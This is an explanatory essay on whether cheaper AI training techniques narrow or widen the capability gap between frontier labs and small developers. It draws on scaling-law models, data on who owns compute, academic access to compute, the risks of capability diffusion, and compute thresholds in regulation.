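Even if OpenAI and Anthropic published all their methods, they could still run them on far more chips than a university or small company could. A cheaper technique lets small developers do things they couldn't afford before, but it also lets the largest developers do more. Whether the gap between them narrows or widens depends on how quickly extra compute stops being useful and on what people want from a model.

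### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe the situation with a simple model. A developer invests i dollars, which buy a compute budget b = f_h(i), where f_h stands for hardware price-performance. The developer then turns the compute into performance, p = f_a(b), where f_a stands for algorithmic efficiency. Putting one function inside the other gives

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

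Both functions improve over time, so the curve of performance against investment shifts upward. This shift lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and raises the performance that a given budget can buy (the performance effect). A technique that everyone can use therefore always produces both effects.

Suppose efficiency improves fourfold a year, and a new capability at first requires a $100 million training run. A company that can spend $1 million can reach it 3.3 years later, and a person with $1,000 can reach it after 8.3 years. By then, a $100 million training run produces a model that would have cost $10 trillion at the start.

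As long as more compute brings better performance, the largest investor stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect new capabilities to appear first at the companies that spend the most, then spread to others. The leaders' advantage is greatest when a small improvement makes a model useful for the first time. For example, language models had to write fairly coherent text before anyone could build a chatbot on them, and at first only the leaders had models good enough to sell.

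The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, where competitors can catch up once the leader reaches it. For example, a program that recognizes a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words. Even then, leaders can keep their customers. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, for example, which makes switching inconvenient. A tiny lead may also be enough in direct competition, where a slightly faster trading program can take most of the profit and a slightly better legal argument can win the case.

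The basic model assumes that everyone's investment stays constant and that everyone can use the new techniques. Pilz and colleagues think both assumptions make small developers look more competitive than they are, because the leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, keep some methods secret and design some of their own chips. But their model only ranks developers and doesn't measure the gaps between them.

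### A gap that peaks and then shrinks

Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gap between a "meek" developer, who spends $1,000 on a training run every year, and a frontier developer, who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by 3.57 each year. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 FLOP. Both developers benefit fully from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the frontier developer's grows 14-fold.

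Putting these rates into the scaling law L = A·C^(−α) + L0 gives each developer's loss. The floor L0 is the same for both, so it cancels out of the difference. With C0 for the starting compute and t for the years since then,

gap = A·C0^(−α) · [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)].

With A = 1070 and α = 0.155, the factor in front is 0.85. The small developer's reducible loss falls by 19% a year, and the frontier developer's falls by 34%.

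| Years | Frontier budget | Reducible loss, $1,000 budget | Reducible loss, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The frontier developer pulls ahead at first but soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the small developer still has plenty. The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling equally fast. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives

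t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α · ln 3.57) = 0.658 / 0.197 = 3.3 years.

After ten years, the frontier developer spends 336,000 times as much as the small one, but its advantage is less than half what it was at its peak.

The starting budget affects the size of the gap but not how long the gap takes to peak, which depends on the growth rates and the exponent. With the older exponent of 0.057, the peak comes nine or ten years after the small developer's budget was last enough for a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was last enough in 2017. For a budget like GPT-2's, they predict a peak in the early to middle 2020s.

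Gundlach and colleagues also convert the gap into the number of tokens an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which model predicts better. That number is 2.65 divided by the gap, or 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. They acknowledge that a small average difference can still hide an important one. For example, very little ordinary text contains sums, but a model has to learn arithmetic to predict them.

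People who only want to run a model catch up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of inference falls ninefold a year, the slowest rate in Epoch AI's data, so a fixed budget runs a model nine times larger each year. Training compute rises with the square of model size. With better algorithms included, the effective compute behind the model a user can afford to run grows about 230-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier, until the user can afford the best model available.

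The evidence for convergence is also stronger for people who use models than for those who train them. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on the MMLU-Pro exam had moved much closer to the best score overall by 2025. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by number of parameters, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow, but they call those data inconclusive.

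### Measures on which the leader stays ahead

A year later, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* narrowed that conclusion. Alex Fogelson wrote it with a team that included Gundlach and both co-authors of the earlier paper. Loss has a floor and exam scores stop at 100%, so on bounded measures like these both developers approach the same limit and the gap between them must eventually close. On an unbounded measure, the gap may stay constant or grow forever.

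The dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of effective compute. If a developer's effective compute grows by a factor a each year, its logarithm after t years is t·log a + log C0. For a leader with the faster growth rate b, it is t·log b + log C0. The ratio of the two settles at log b / log a, which is 1.93 for the growth rates of 14 and 3.92. Taking the logarithm again turns this constant ratio into a constant difference. So if performance rises in step with log log C, the leader keeps a fixed advantage. If it rises more slowly, the gap closes, and if it rises faster, the gap widens. (The proof assumes that performance doesn't speed up and slow down erratically.)

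Very few practical measures without a ceiling would rise as slowly as log log C. Starting from 10^20 FLOP, compute would have to grow to about 10^54 FLOP to raise log log C by one, using natural logarithms.

Whether a measure has a ceiling can depend on how it is expressed. Suppose a model has to get all T tokens of an answer right, and its reducible loss per token is L. Its chance of success is about e^(−LT), so when errors are rare, the error rate is roughly LT. Halving the error rate therefore requires halving the loss, which takes 2^(1/0.155), or roughly 90, times as much compute. Cutting the error rate tenfold takes 2.8 million times as much. Accuracy as a percentage can't rise above 100, but engineers also measure reliability in "nines", which count how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, and that scale has no upper limit.

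The length of the tasks a model can finish also has no upper limit. If a task consists of independent steps and each fails with probability ε, the longest task the model can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. The table applies this to the two developers in Gundlach and colleagues' example, assuming that both start with a 10% error rate per step and that errors fall in proportion to reducible loss.

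| Years | Error per step, $1,000 budget | Error per step, frontier | Task length, $1,000 budget | Task length, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 3.3 | 4.93% | 2.55% | 14 steps | 27 steps |
| 10 | 1.20% | 0.17% | 57 steps | 410 steps |
| 20 | 0.145% | 0.003% | 480 steps | 25,000 steps |

The difference in error rates peaks at 2.4 percentage points and falls to 0.14 after twenty years, while the frontier model's advantage in task length grows from twofold to fiftyfold.

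Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two software engineers. One checks a coding agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. Over time, this engineer will notice less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible job and will always prefer the frontier model. Fogelson and colleagues expect some uses to spread widely and others to stay with the largest developers. For work that companies now give to agents, task length is probably the more relevant measure, which favors concentration.

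The gap in time also keeps growing, even when measured by loss. After ten years, the small developer in the example has the loss that the frontier developer had after 5.2 years, a lag of 4.8 years. After twenty years, the lag is 9.6 years. This applies to people who train their own models on a fixed budget. Those who download a model someone else trained can stay within about a year of the frontier using a gaming graphics card.

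### If large budgets gain more

Both papers assume that better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments on the Transformer, which suggest that new methods have helped large training runs far more than small ones.

The example is easy to rework. Their estimate for very small runs, of about 10^16 FLOP, was a 20-fold gain over a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. With hardware improving 1.4-fold, the small developer's effective compute grows about 1.9-fold a year instead of 3.92-fold. If the frontier developer's still grows 14-fold:

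| | Shared gains | Smaller gains for the small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Peak of the gap | 3.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Gap at the peak | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Gap after 10 years | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Gap falls below 0.1 | after about 9 years | after about 22 years |

This illustration is not a forecast, and it probably exaggerates. Even at the start, $1,000 buys 10,000 times as much compute as the runs behind the 1.35 figure used. With the 1.6-fold yearly gain that the same research found at 10^18 FLOP, the peak is 0.35 and comes after 4.2 years.

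Fogelson and colleagues reply that an algorithm that favors large budgets has the same effect as faster growth in the leader's spending, so gaps on bounded measures still close eventually. They say the same of secret methods, provided that some progress continues to reach everyone. This is mathematically correct, but a gap that takes two decades to close is permanent for most practical purposes, since few companies or regulators can wait that long.

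### Who has the compute

In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (cited in Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, 2026). OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. By the same estimates, Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud providers. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute, and the five developers with the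 most compute together probably used less than half. The remainder ran other workloads, such as other companies' language models, recommendation systems and image generators.

That share could grow quickly. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's supply was growing threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of that supply and those growth rates continued, Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

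A limit of this kind would also apply to Gundlach and colleagues' frontier developer, whose training run would cost $195 billion in the fifteenth year. They found that if the developer's spending stops growing after five years, the gap in loss changes little, because returns have already diminished so much by then.

The cost of a single frontier run is harder to establish. Pilz and colleagues give costs of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since stopped disclosing details such as dataset size and training time for several of their largest systems. The $170 million estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP, based on DeepSeek's price and speed, is therefore only a rough guide.

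Total spending is much larger. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

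Public funding for AI computing is much smaller than private spending. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up an operations center for a permanent national AI research resource, according to Allen and Taufer. Anthropic was spending about that much on compute every eight hours. The pilot for the national resource supported roughly 900 research teams and educators. But access to earlier shared computers was uneven. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023.

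### Does the shortage hold research back?

A good deal of research on large general-purpose models can be done with only a few GPUs. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues collected papers on these models from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Academic groups wrote 4,851 of the papers and companies wrote 1,425. Papers with more GPUs had only slightly more citations, although the link was stronger when Hao and colleagues measured computing speed instead of counting chips. Accepted and rejected papers at one conference had used very similar amounts of compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers from leading language-processing conferences.

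An older survey by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that AI researchers worried more about a shortage of talented people than about compute.

These results are more reassuring about how much academics can publish than about what they can study. Only 13% of the papers Hao and colleagues examined concerned pretraining, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. About 85% studied how to run or adapt existing models, most often Meta's Llama models. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable new AI models, and Epoch AI found none from a university. Researchers who couldn't afford to study pretraining at all would also be missing from a sample of published papers. The data on GPUs are poor, because only about one paper in six reported how many it used.

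### The case against "bigger is better"

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2025), Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker argue that the field's preference for size is itself harmful. They accept that scale is sometimes useful but think researchers overvalue it and undervalue other work.

In their account, the preference for large models reinforces itself. Large models score highest on the few benchmarks that define the state of the art, and reviewers then ask everyone else for larger experiments. Most universities can't afford these, so their researchers seek partnerships with companies that can, and have less reason to challenge those companies' approach. Problems that don't need large models get less attention, even when the results would be valuable. For example, simple statistical methods predicted the outcome of epilepsy surgery as well as deep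 learning did. For data in tables, which most businesses have, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and train much faster.

Part of the argument about power is that young AI companies depend on larger ones for money and technology. Three cloud companies supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023, and much of such funding goes back to cloud companies as payment for compute. A start-up's supplier can also become its competitor. Jasper built a writing assistant on OpenAI's models before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which offered much the same service. Varoquaux and colleagues add that financial pressure influences decisions that affect everyone. In 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on military uses of its models, and the public had no say.

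Varoquaux and colleagues don't expect efficiency to spread capability. AlexNet showed that a few GPUs could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors, which might have made AI research affordable to almost anyone, but developers used the savings to train far larger networks. Varoquaux and colleagues want to change what researchers reward instead. They repeat the *Green AI* proposal that papers should report the resources used to produce a result, and they want researchers to compare large systems with simple alternatives. They also ask reviewers not to demand experiments more expensive than those in the paper, and propose giving as much credit for matching an old result with fewer resources as for improving on it.

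Their examples show convincingly that many useful tasks don't need a large model. Their claim that the benefits of size level off holds for the tasks they plot, such as outlining organs in medical scans, but it is weaker as a general statement because leading language models have since kept improving with larger training runs. It is also hard to tell how much research the preference for size has displaced, because nobody knows what the same researchers would otherwise have studied.

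### Cheap access on someone else's terms

The usual reply is that large developers spread capability more widely than small ones could. Very few people want to train a model, and a person who pays a dollar for a few hundred thousand words of output benefits from a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Pilz and colleagues leave this out of their basic model by assuming that people can use only what they train themselves. They then drop the assumption and note that people with little compute can use a paid service to get abilities they could never have produced. Some services also let customers fine-tune the model.

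High fixed costs strengthen this reply. A company with $895 billion in commitments can't recover them from a few customers, so it has a strong reason to sell to as many people as possible. The price of a given level of ability has fallen very quickly.

But a customer of such a service has no control over it. The developer can raise the price, change the model, forbid certain uses or keep its best system for itself. A few companies can therefore own models that many people use. The reply answers the complaint that ordinary people can't benefit from large models, but it does little to answer Varoquaux and colleagues' objection that a few companies decide how the technology develops.

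Developers can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. This gives users more independence, but it is also the main safety argument against releasing such models.

### Wider access to dangerous capabilities

Wider access to AI spreads harmful abilities along with useful ones. Pilz and colleagues expect abilities such as finding security flaws or helping to design a biological weapon to appear first in the most expensive models, and later in models that many more people can train. During this delay, developers can test their models for such abilities and warn governments, which can then tighten controls on the other things an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment or custom DNA. The delay ends immediately if a developer releases the model's parameters.

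During that time, the leaders' better models can also help with defense, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well if attack is inherently easier than defense. For example, a very capable protein model might still not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

Fogelson and colleagues' distinction between measures also applies here. Some harms need only a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a beginner through the crucial steps of making a weapon. Once cheap models reach that level, the frontier's lead makes little difference. The lead still matters when an attacker's success depends on speed, the number of targets or how well the defender's systems respond.

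Opinions about diffusion also depend on how many badly behaved models it takes to cause a catastrophe. If one at the frontier level is enough, every additional developer adds risk, and the danger depends on the least safe model anyone can get. If well-behaved models can hold the others in check, having many of them may offer protection. Gundlach and colleagues point out that concentration is dangerous too. While a few developers lead, they have time for safety research, but they can also accumulate power.

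### Rules based on training compute

Regulators have used training compute to decide which models to scrutinize, because they can count it easily and estimate it before training begins. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. Rising efficiency makes such thresholds less reliable in two ways.

Better algorithms let equally capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 4.6 × 10^23 in three years. If small runs benefit less, with a gain of 1.6-fold a year, it will still take 2.4 × 10^24. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are already below the American threshold, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro is just below the European one too. Specialized models can need even less compute. The first AlphaFold took only about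 10^20 FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen.

Meanwhile, cheaper chips push more ordinary developers above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At DeepSeek's price and speed, that much compute cost about $17 million. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the same run will cost about $3 million in five years, when a model trained with that much compute may be far behind the frontier and pose no new risk. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms would cover even more developers, eventually including university groups and hobbyists. Raising it to follow the frontier would exempt models that were worrying enough to regulate a few years earlier.

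A compute threshold is still a reasonable way to find new capabilities when they first appear, because the largest training runs are the most likely to produce them. Pilz and colleagues say that overseeing the biggest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Fogelson and colleagues' reasoning implies a similar limit for export controls on chips, which delay a rival on any bounded measure but don't stop it, as long as the rival's own chips and algorithms keep improving.

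For capabilities that have already spread, Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms or the publication of new research. These are all harder to measure than FLOP, and restricting publication would also keep cheaper techniques from the small developers who need them most.
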